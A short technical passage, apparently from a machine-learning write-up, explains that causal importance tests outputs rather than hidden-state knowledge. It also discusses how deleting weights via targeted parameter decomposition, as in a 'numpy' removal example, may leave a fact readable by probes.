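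Causal importance is also a test of outputs, so an importance of 0 doesn't mean that the hidden states lack the knowledge. In a recipe that mentions France, a piece might write "Paris" into the hidden state at that word even though nothing later in the text depends on it. The piece would correctly have an importance of 0 there, but a probe could still read "Paris" from the hidden state when the piece is in place.

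For permanent removal, deleting weights has an advantage over training the output to ignore a fact, because a deleted piece can no longer write the fact into any hidden state. But other pieces might write the same information in a form that the output doesn't use, and selecting pieces by causal importance would miss them. The numpy deletion in targeted parameter decomposition stopped the completion, but testing whether the association remains in the hidden states would require training probes on the edited model and comparing it with a model that had never seen numpy.
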